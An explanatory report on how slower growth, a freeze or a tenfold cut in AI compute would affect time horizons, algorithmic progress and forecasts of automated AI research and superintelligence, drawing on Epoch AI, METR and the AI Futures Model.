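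The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The acceleration in programming and mathematics is probably real, though its size is uncertain. It may not extend to other kinds of work, because computers can check answers automatically in these two fields, which makes it easier for laboratories to train models on them.

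### How GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet it scored 12 points higher on the ECI. The best non-reasoning models had taken two years to gain about that much. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, but the improvement was less sudden than those dates suggest, because by April OpenAI's o3 had already scored more than nine points above GPT-4.5.

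Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three times as much as GPT-4, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

More compute still improved GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as their trend predicted. OpenAI had also found a way to improve its models with less compute.

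The method that needed less compute was post-training. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to be more useful. For reasoning models, post-training includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards correct answers. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

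In Epoch AI's simplified illustration, a model trained with the old methods might need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, a model could perform equally well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

In principle, OpenAI could have used these techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, experiment compute or good training problems to do so while Anthropic's models were ahead in programming.

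GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Whitfill and colleagues relate progress to total R&D compute, so GPT-5's smaller final training run doesn't by itself contradict their model.

The size of the improvement is harder to reconcile with it. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, about 60 times as long. At a sensitivity of 0.454, GPT-5's threefold increase in training compute accounts for only a 1.7-fold increase in the horizon. To explain the rest, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow about 27x a year between the two releases, compared with the 3.5x that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Even if METR overestimated GPT-5's horizon and underestimated GPT-4's by as much as its confidence intervals allow,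 the required growth would still be about 8x a year. Either algorithms improved unusually fast, or the sensitivity, which was measured on models without reasoning training, is too low for models with it.

### Why progress sped up

Reasoning training fits the timing best. Post-training used so little compute at first that laboratories could increase it many times over without making the whole training run much more expensive. Epoch AI cites one estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that pace, post-training would rise from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. After that, any large increase would need a much larger total budget.

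For this reason, Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that post-training compute probably couldn't keep growing so fast for much more than a year. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that progress will return to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027. A commenter on the online post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the whole effect might be a one-time gain worth less than a year of progress.

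The gain has already lasted longer than that on the ECI. In September 2024 the trend for reasoning models was nearly 5 points above that for other models, a lead of about nine months at the older pace. By June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the lead had grown to about 18 points, or nearly three years. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put the rate of progress at 14 points a year. Progress could still slow, but the initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of the lead.

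Laboratories also moved compute from final training runs to experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this should have slowed progress. If training compute stays flat while experiment compute grows 4x a year, effective compute grows only as fast as algorithms improve, which was 3.5x a year in the earlier example. The horizon would then double every 15 months instead of every seven. Moving compute can explain the faster progress only if the compute went to something more productive than the model allows for, such as developing reasoning training.

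The model also leaves out the compute used to run AI models. Reasoning models use more of it because they generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *METR Time Horizons* cites an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that this extra compute was the main cause of recent gains, and says that if so, progress should slow again soon. Epoch AI can't separate its effect from those of other causes, because longer reasoning and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months.

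AI systems that help with AI research probably didn't cause the original acceleration. The longest horizon METR had measured by October 2024 was about half an hour, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that AI companies could double the pace of their own R&D once models have horizons of around six months.

Reasoning training was an algorithmic advance that improved models before laboratories had to use much compute on it in final training runs. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much experiment compute it took to develop. Whitfill and colleagues' formula might describe the average effect of many such advances, but it can't predict when the next one will come or how large it will be.

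The acceleration doesn't show that AI progress would continue if compute growth slowed, either. Leading laboratories' compute grew quickly throughout the period METR's measurements cover, so there is no example of what happens to time horizons when that growth halves.

### How much a halving would matter now

Slower compute growth delays a milestone by an amount that depends on how fast AI was progressing before the slowdown. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts a month of work as 167 hours and compares it to the first project a newly hired programmer might do. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about five more doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take if horizon growth is proportional to compute growth and the slowdown takes full effect at once.

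| Doubling time before the slowdown | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months, the recent pace according to *METR Time Horizons* | 17 months | 35 months |
| 7 months, the long-run average | 35 months | 70 months |

If laboratories can sustain the recent pace, halving compute growth would only return progress to its long-run average. If the gains from reasoning training run out at the same time, AI would take four times as long to reach one-month tasks.

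Compute growth is expected to slow by less than half. If compute grows 2.5x to 3.2x a year instead of 4x, a doubling time of 3.5 months would lengthen to between 4 and 5.5 months, which is still shorter than the average since 2019.

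## How much algorithmic progress depends on compute?

When compute grows more slowly, so do training runs, and algorithms might also improve more slowly. The proportional model of time horizons is based on the assumption that they do. In their tenfold calculation, Genewein and colleagues instead treat algorithmic progress as a separate factor that continues regardless of the supply of chips.

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If compute growth then falls to 2.5x but algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute still grows 7.5x a year.

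If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, a drop in compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year also slows algorithmic progress. On a log scale, 2.5x growth is 57% as fast as 5x growth, so algorithmic progress would fall from 3x a year to 3^0.57, or about 1.9x. Effective compute would then grow only about 4.7x a year. A gain that used to take four years would take seven, compared with 5.4 if algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute.

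### How fast algorithms have improved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) derived the threefold figure in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 of how well language models predict text. The compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The estimate is a historical average and covers only pre-training.

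Later estimates are higher. A December 2025 paper by Ho and other researchers compared models by their benchmark results and found a gain of 6x a year, with intervals for different model families from 2x to 50x. Two other methods in the same paper gave 10x and 20x. Ho lists these results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own best guess there, which covers all of training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

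The highest figures are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a dozen scores on a benchmark index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines. He expected it to fall about 20x the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

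Scher's individual lines ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader said this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and pointed out that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. Scher and the reader agreed, though, that 3x a year is too low for catch-up progress.

A developer that is behind can progress much faster than one at the frontier, because it knows that a result is possible and can often train its model on the output of a better one, which is called distillation. The leading laboratory has no better model to learn from, so Scher's figures are a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve.

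The lower estimates are uncertain too. Ho's 2024 calculation assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill, one of the researchers behind the time-horizon model, objected that this could bias the result in either direction. Ho accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than he estimated. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also argues that the agreement between three popular estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, is misleading, because two of them concern training and the third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mainly because of distillation.

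None of these estimates shows how fast algorithms would have improved if compute had stayed constant. Compute and algorithmic efficiency both rose throughout the period, so it's hard to tell from historical data how much the efficiency gains depended on compute.

### Old and new algorithms at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a model at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. The model was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. The parts they replaced included the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training.

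Most of the newer components each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues then compared the full modern design with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers began to replace in 2017. All the changes together made training 7.9x as efficient, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data and other techniques they hadn't tested, which raised the total to about 76x. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000x over roughly the same decade.

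To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, and subtracted the part that no model could avoid. The rest followed a simple rule:

avoidable loss = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so Transformers gain more from extra compute. With these exponents, an LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to improve as much as a Transformer does with 10 times the compute, so each tenfold increase multiplies the Transformer's efficiency advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, this advantage grew from about 8x to 29x as the models got better. A Transformer with 2017-style parts had an α of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed how well the design scales.

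A second improvement also matters more at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, a study of a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but differ more as compute increases.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers improved efficiency by 352x, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7x, and everything else by 2.6x. These gains multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may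 substantially slow algorithmic progress.

They also show how growth in compute can be mistaken for a steady flow of new ideas. Suppose nobody improves the modern Transformer, but developers train it with 4.1x more compute every year. Its efficiency still appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, though it doesn't grow at all relative to an earlier Transformer. The apparent growth relative to the LSTM would fall to about 37% a year if compute grew only 2.5x a year, and to zero if compute stopped growing.

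A compute slowdown wouldn't remove 88% of algorithmic progress, however, because Transformers are better than LSTMs even at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. That version extrapolated to 2025 and put the scale-dependent share at 91%, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by their MIT laboratory. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with growing compute, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven.

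By this measure, about half of algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. But almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which can happen only once. Unless researchers find something else as important, progress at fixed compute would be much slower than a doubling every 13 months.

The main weakness of these results is the extrapolation. The largest LSTM experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues apply the results to 100,000 times as much compute. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The study also covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning training became important.

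### Ideas that need large experiments

The Transformer's advantage is larger in models that use more compute. Algorithmic progress can also depend on compute because researchers may need large experiments to discover which ideas work.

The Kaplan rule is an example, because later research found that it was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had based it on models that were too small. Ho reports for Epoch AI that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Filtering training data may be one of them. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped models trained with little compute, while models trained with enough compute did best on unfiltered data.

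Researchers can also miss a good idea because it barely helps small models. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, in which case small experiments would lead researchers to abandon them.

These two kinds of dependence would slow progress in different ways. If a laboratory stops increasing the compute of its final training runs, it immediately stops getting larger gains from scale-dependent methods it already knows. If its experiment compute stops growing, it can still test about as many ideas as the year before, and it may be able to run a few more large experiments by running fewer small ones. But it can't learn what works at scales too large for it to test. The evidence so far is inconclusive on whether more researchers could make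 up for missing experiments.

Forethought argues that if new methods become useful only at larger scales, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found. Progress at fixed compute could therefore be faster or slower than in the past, and a laboratory with a fixed but very large amount of compute might discover much more than today's laboratories could. Larger scale also makes important ideas easier to notice. Even a badly built Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM, so researchers need less skill to see which design is better.

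### Better data

Genewein and colleagues say the progress came largely from many small changes that add up, rather than from a few large, scale-dependent breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations count against this, because the combined gain from the small changes they tested was less than the sum of the separate gains. But their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, and untested small changes could account for part of the difference.

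Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on fairly raw web pages. They now select and clean the text much more carefully, and add text that other AI models wrote for training.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training method and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Both together made it about 15 times as efficient, or 1.57 times per year, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

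This is well below Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate. Patel and Han think their experiments were too small to show many of the gains, which would fit Gundlach and colleagues' explanation. But Patel and Han also measured performance on relatively easy multiple-choice questions, and harder programming or mathematics tests might have given a different result.

Better data might keep improving AI models even if compute grew more slowly. Patel and Han's models improved with no increase in training compute, mostly because of data. But Patel and Han doubt that larger models gain as much from careful data selection, because a large model can learn from a huge collection of mixed quality. Most of the collections they tested came from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving their data indefinitely by selecting the best parts of a fixed archive.

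Some model improvements may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They counted a fixed gain of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought cites two studies with larger gains, one of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain increases with compute.

### Efficiency gains by developers with little compute

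The best evidence that algorithms can improve without more compute comes from small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. It also cites Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 1.5x a year at small scale, which would give only 17x over seven years.

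The two figures may measure slightly different things, because training time also falls when chips get faster. If chips accounted for 1.5x a year of the gain, algorithms would account for only 1.7x, which would still be faster than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

In a larger example, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI trained both with about the same compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the scores of earlier models, Ho calculates that algorithmic efficiency grew 2x to 5x a year.

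The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. Distillation may explain part of this. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of the training compute. But estimates of a distilled model's compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. So DeepSeek's success is good evidence that followers can save compute, but much weaker evidence that the leaders could advance without it.

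The GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples are more informative, although gpt-oss-20b may also have learned from a larger model. They make it likely that some algorithmic gains remain when training compute stays the same. But they can't show that progress would continue without growth in experiment compute, because the laboratories and universities that developed these methods were getting more chips throughout the period.

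### Between 7.5x and 4.7x

In Forethought's comparison, about half of the logarithmic growth in algorithmic efficiency depended on growing compute. If the same is true of the 3x in the opening example, slowing compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year reduces algorithmic growth to about 2.4x a year, and effective compute grows 5.9x a year. The table compares this with the two extremes. It also includes Ho's guess that algorithms are improving 10x a year, which would mean effective compute grows 50x a year before the slowdown. The percentages compare each logarithmic growth rate with its rate before the slowdown.

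| Share of algorithmic growth that depends on compute | Effective compute, if algorithms were improving 3x | Effective compute, if algorithms were improving 10x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5x a year (74%) | 25x a year (82%) |
| Half | 5.9x a year (66%) | 15x a year (70%) |
| All | 4.7x a year (57%) | 9.3x a year (57%) |

The middle row fits the evidence on pre-training best, because models have improved at fixed compute but more slowly than at the frontier. The last row remains possible if researchers need ever larger experiments to find new ideas. There is less evidence on reasoning training, which has driven much of the recent progress. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of training curves, a sign that their gains depend on scale. But according to Forethought, no study has clearly shown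 how the efficiency gain from reasoning training changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. Forethought still expects the gain to depend strongly on scale, because a model must solve some problems by itself before training can reward correct answers.

Faster algorithmic progress makes AI less vulnerable to a chip shortage if algorithms are independent of compute, because compute then contributes a smaller part of total progress. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the slowdown in compute reduces the overall growth rate to 57% of its previous value, however fast algorithms were improving.

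## What happens if compute stops growing or is cut tenfold?

A collapse in investment or an international agreement could stop the growth of compute entirely, or leave laboratories with far fewer chips than they have now. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) can simulate both cases. Several of the people behind *AI 2027* helped build it to forecast when AI systems will take over AI research and how fast AI will improve after that.

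### How the model works

The model follows the leading AI company, whose effective compute determines how capable its AI is. As the AI becomes more capable, it takes over more of the company's programming. The number of experiments the company completes depends on both its experiment compute and the programming done by people and AI systems.

The model multiplies this by *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The product is research effort, which here includes experiment compute. Research effort improves algorithms according to the research growth law, with its difficulty exponent β. Better algorithms make the AI more capable, and the cycle starts again. The model doesn't include data separately, which in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms.

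The first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI system that can replace a company's entire programming staff. A *superhuman AI researcher* can also replace the company's human researchers. *Superintelligence* outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional. Takeoff is the period between the automated coder and superintelligence.

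The authors warn that only some of the model's settings rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses, so each author uses different values. Several settings come from interviews and surveys of AI researchers. Of these, the most important for a chip shortage is the estimate that ten times the experiment compute would give a laboratory about 2.5 times the research effort. Others cover the effect of additional programmers and how much better the best researchers' taste is than the average researcher's, though one survey on taste had only 12 respondents.

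### Stopping growth in 2027 or 2029

The table shows what the model predicts with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors. When compute stops growing, the company keeps the training and experiment compute it already has and continues to hire people.

| Growth of compute | Automated coder arrives | Time from automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
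| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

If growth stops at the start of 2027, the automated coder takes about 12 years to arrive instead of three, so progress is four times slower. If growth stops two years later, the remaining wait lengthens only from 1.2 to 2.2 years, and takeoff takes about three times as long as the 1.3 years it would take with growing compute. The true effect on takeoff is probably a little larger, because the model leaves out AI systems that help design and build better chips, which would shorten takeoff further if compute kept growing.

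The date matters so much because a freeze leaves the laboratory with all the chips it already has, and it falls behind only gradually, as it misses the chips it would have bought. If its compute would have grown threefold a year, then after one year it has a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years a ninth. A laboratory that is a year away from the automated coder when the freeze begins gets there before most of this loss builds up.

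The later freeze also leaves the laboratory with more compute. If its number of chips grows 2x to 3x a year, it has four to nine times as many at the start of 2029 as at the start of 2027. Its AI systems do more of the research by then.

### Where the fourfold slowdown comes from

A simpler calculation with the model's main settings gives a result close to the fourfold figure. In the model, experiment compute is growing about 3x a year, slowing to about 2x by 2030 if there is no breakthrough in AI. If ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, compute growth of 2x to 3x a year multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year. Additional staff multiply it by another 1.1 to 1.2.

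At the middle of these ranges, research effort grows about 1.6x a year, and experiment compute supplies roughly 70% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 30% of its former rate. The slowdown would be gradual because β makes improvements harder to find as they accumulate, so with fewer already made, the next one would be easier to find than it would otherwise have been.

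| Years after compute stops growing | Rate of algorithmic progress, relative to before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 12 | 34% |
| Eventually | 30% |

Over the first 12 years of the freeze, algorithmic progress averages about half its former rate, and compute growth contributes nothing. If each supplied half the growth in effective compute before the freeze, AI now progresses at about a quarter of its former speed.

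For the 2029 freeze, the same calculation gives a 2.6x slowdown, compared with 1.8x in the full model. The full model's slowdown is probably smaller because AI systems do more of the work by 2029, and because compute growth was already slowing, so the freeze removes less of it.

### How the forecasts have moved since

The default date of 2030 is now later than most of the project's own forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and by August it was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Eli Lifland's median was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. All three forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

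These differences change how long a freeze in January 2027 would delay the automated coder. On Kokotajlo's August forecast, the automated coder would then be only ten months away. If a freeze that close to it slows progress 1.8-fold, as in the 2029 run, the delay is about eight months. On Lifland's forecast, the automated coder would be three years away, much as in the original run, and the delay could be close to nine years. Most of the gap between the two delays comes from how near each forecaster thinks the automated coder is.

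The latest forecasts are earlier still. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, from which they calculated that AI systems already make AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 2027 arrival was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

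That miss is a reason to trust the freeze runs less, because they depend on the same assumptions about how AI systems speed up research. If the model underestimates how much AI labour contributes, it may also overestimate how much a laboratory needs more chips. The compute figures are also out of date. The AI Futures Project said in August that it had not updated the model's input data since December 2025, and Halstead later expected more spending on chips than he had in December.

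### Cutting compute tenfold

Unlike a freeze, which lets a laboratory keep its chips, a tenfold cut takes away nine-tenths of them. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, this makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The cut applies equally to experiments, final training runs and the chips that run AI researchers.

The sixfold figure compares two laboratories whose compute and staff have stopped growing, one of which has also lost 90% of its chips. The slowdown therefore comes on top of the effect of the freeze. If takeoff took four years with frozen compute, as in the 2029 run, a sixfold slowdown would stretch it to 24 years.

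The simulated slowdown hardly depends on when the cut happens. With the model's other settings at their middle values, the slowdown ranges from 5.2x to about 6x across levels of AI capability. For a cut two years before the automated coder, the median is about 5x.

### Why better algorithms need new training

Most models of AI progress calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a laboratory has ever used by its current algorithmic efficiency. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but it gives the wrong answer after a sudden cut.

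Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of effective compute and adds 100 more every year. After a tenfold cut, it adds only 10 a year. Its researchers then find a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. Under the usual formula, effective compute jumps from 100 to 200 units, as if the new method had improved training runs that finished years earlier. But the laboratory gains nothing until it trains with the new method. It now adds 20 units a year, so it needs five years to reach 200.

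Dividing past training compute by ten would be wrong in the other direction. That would make effective compute fall immediately from 100 to 10 units, even though the laboratory still has its best model and can continue to train it.

The modified model therefore applies each new algorithm only to the training that follows it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted this method in its main model, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce compute for AI development. The change also slowed takeoff somewhat in the project's forecasts.

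The method treats all of a laboratory's training as one continuous run, which probably understates the harm from the cut. Laboratories sometimes have to start from scratch, for example to use a new type of network, and rebuilding a model takes much longer with a tenth of the chips. But a real laboratory wouldn't need to cut everything equally, and could protect whichever use of its chips contributed most to progress.

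### A formula for the slowdown

The size of the slowdown follows from a few equations. T is the compute used for training each year, S is algorithmic efficiency and E is the effective compute built up so far. Since the laboratory adds T × S units a year:

growth rate of E = T × S ÷ E

Right after a tenfold cut, T is a tenth of what it was, so effective compute grows a tenth as fast. Progress then partly recovers because algorithms keep improving while E grows slowly, so each year's training adds a larger percentage to the total. The recovery ends once E grows at the same rate as S.

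From then on, the growth rate of S equals T × S ÷ E. If the laboratory with fewer chips progresses N times more slowly than the other at the same level of effective compute, its T × S must be N times smaller. But its T is ten times smaller, so its algorithms must be 10 ÷ N times as efficient as the other's. It takes longer to reach the same level of capability, but gets there with better algorithms.

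Those better algorithms make further improvements harder to find. In the AI Futures Model, the growth rate of S is proportional to research effort divided by S^β. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of k, the growth rate of S is lower by k and by an additional (10 ÷ N)^β:

N = k × (10 ÷ N)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If k is 2.5, the surveyed value, and β is 1, then N is the square root of 25, or 5. The laboratory with fewer chips has algorithms twice as efficient at the same level of capability. It does 2.5 times less research, and each improvement is twice as hard to find, so its progress is five times slower.

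If β is close to zero, improvements don't get harder to find and N equals k, so progress slows only 2.5-fold. If β is very large, algorithms barely improve however much research the laboratory does, so progress depends on training compute alone and slows tenfold.

If research effort were proportional to experiment compute, k would be 10, and N would also be 10 whatever the value of β. At the opposite extreme, a laboratory might not need experiments at all, so k would be 1. Even then, with a β of 1, progress would slow 3.2-fold because the laboratory would have fewer chips for training.

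### Slower growth, a freeze and a smaller stock of chips

These results are easy to confuse with the effect of slower growth. For a laboratory whose R&D compute has been growing 4x a year, the table shows how much it would have after three years.

| Change | R&D compute after three years, relative to before the change |
|---|---|
| No change | 64x |
| Growth halves, to 2x a year | 8x |
| Tenfold cut, then growth of 4x a year | 6.4x |
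| Growth stops | 1x |
| Tenfold cut, then no growth | 0.1x |

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving compute growth halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and stopping compute growth would eventually bring that rate towards zero. In the AI Futures Model, progress can continue at a quarter of its former speed in the 2027 freeze because the model also includes labour, which keeps growing.

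A tenfold cut causes the sixfold slowdown only if compute stays at the lower level. It is much less damaging if growth resumes straight afterwards. At 4x a year, a laboratory needs 20 months to multiply its compute by ten, so after the cut its compute stays 20 months behind where it would have been. The laboratory keeps its existing AI model and algorithms, so in models of this kind the cut can delay progress by at most 20 months. After a little over three years, the laboratory has more compute than if it had kept all its chips but grown its compute at only 2x a year.

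Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move chips from capabilities R&D to uses such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities R&D. Capping that share at 15% would cut the compute for capabilities R&D about 4.3-fold, but it could then grow with the company's total compute.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. That is close to the longest delay the argument above allows, because a 4.3-fold cut sets capabilities R&D back by just under 13 months if total compute grows 4x a year.

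### How much depends on the survey

The survey's 2.5x estimate is a guess about a situation that researchers at leading laboratories haven't experienced. Other forecasters have used the same number, but they also based it partly on polls and guesses, so their agreement adds little evidence. The estimate also describes the effect of extra compute at about today's level, while the calculations apply it to much larger changes and to later years.

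The estimated slowdown from a compute freeze depends only partly on the survey. Half of the effect comes from the assumption that compute directly supplies half the growth in effective compute. The survey affects only how much algorithmic progress slows. If ten times the compute gave 1.5 times the research effort, the simplified calculation would put the slowdown at about 3x instead of 4x. If it gave 4.5 times the research effort, the slowdown would be a little over 5x.

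The next table applies the formula for the tenfold cut to the same three values.

| Difficulty exponent (β) | Research effort falls 1.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1x slower | 3.1x | 5.1x |
| 0.4 | 2.6x | 3.7x | 5.7x |
| 1 | 3.9x | 5.0x | 6.7x |
| 2 | 5.3x | 6.3x | 7.7x |

The value of β depends largely on how fast algorithms are improving now, and that rate is the main source of uncertainty in the simulations. If research effort grows 1.6x a year, the growth law's steady-state rule gives a β of about 0.4 if algorithms improve 3x a year and about 0.2 if they improve 10x a year.

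At these values, the surveyed 2.5x gives a slowdown of 3x to 4x, well below the simulated median of 6x. This is probably because experiment compute matters more during takeoff than it does now. Under the model's default settings, once AI systems supply plenty of labour, research effort rises with experiment compute to the power 0.65, so a tenfold compute cut reduces it about 4.5-fold. With a β of 0.4, the slowdown is then 5.7x, close to the simulated median.

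The sixfold figure therefore depends on an assumption about future laboratories as well as on researchers' views of their current ones. It could be right, because a laboratory with a tenth of the chips might miss methods that work only at large scale. But AI systems might find ways to learn more from small experiments, which would bring the slowdown closer to threefold.

The simulations narrow the answer only modestly. For any value of β, the formula gives a slowdown between k and 10. With the surveyed value of k, that range is 2.5x to 10x, even without simulations. The simulations' 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x covers more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

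## Can more researchers make up for slower compute growth?

Research effort here combines experiment compute with the work of researchers. A laboratory that can't get enough chips can still hire people, but whether hiring could offset the shortage depends on how much research people can do without more experiments. In the AI Futures Model, human research labour at the leading company currently doubles every year, and its growth slows to about 1.5x a year by 2030 if there is no breakthrough in AI.

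### How fast laboratories hire

Published headcounts roughly support the doubling. OpenAI grew about 2.1x a year, from 770 employees in late 2023 (according to The Information) to about 4,500 in March 2026. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a target of about 8,000 by the end of the year, citing unnamed sources of the *Financial Times*, which would continue the same pace. Other estimates for OpenAI range from 1.6x a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to 2.3x in Ho and Whitfill's essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

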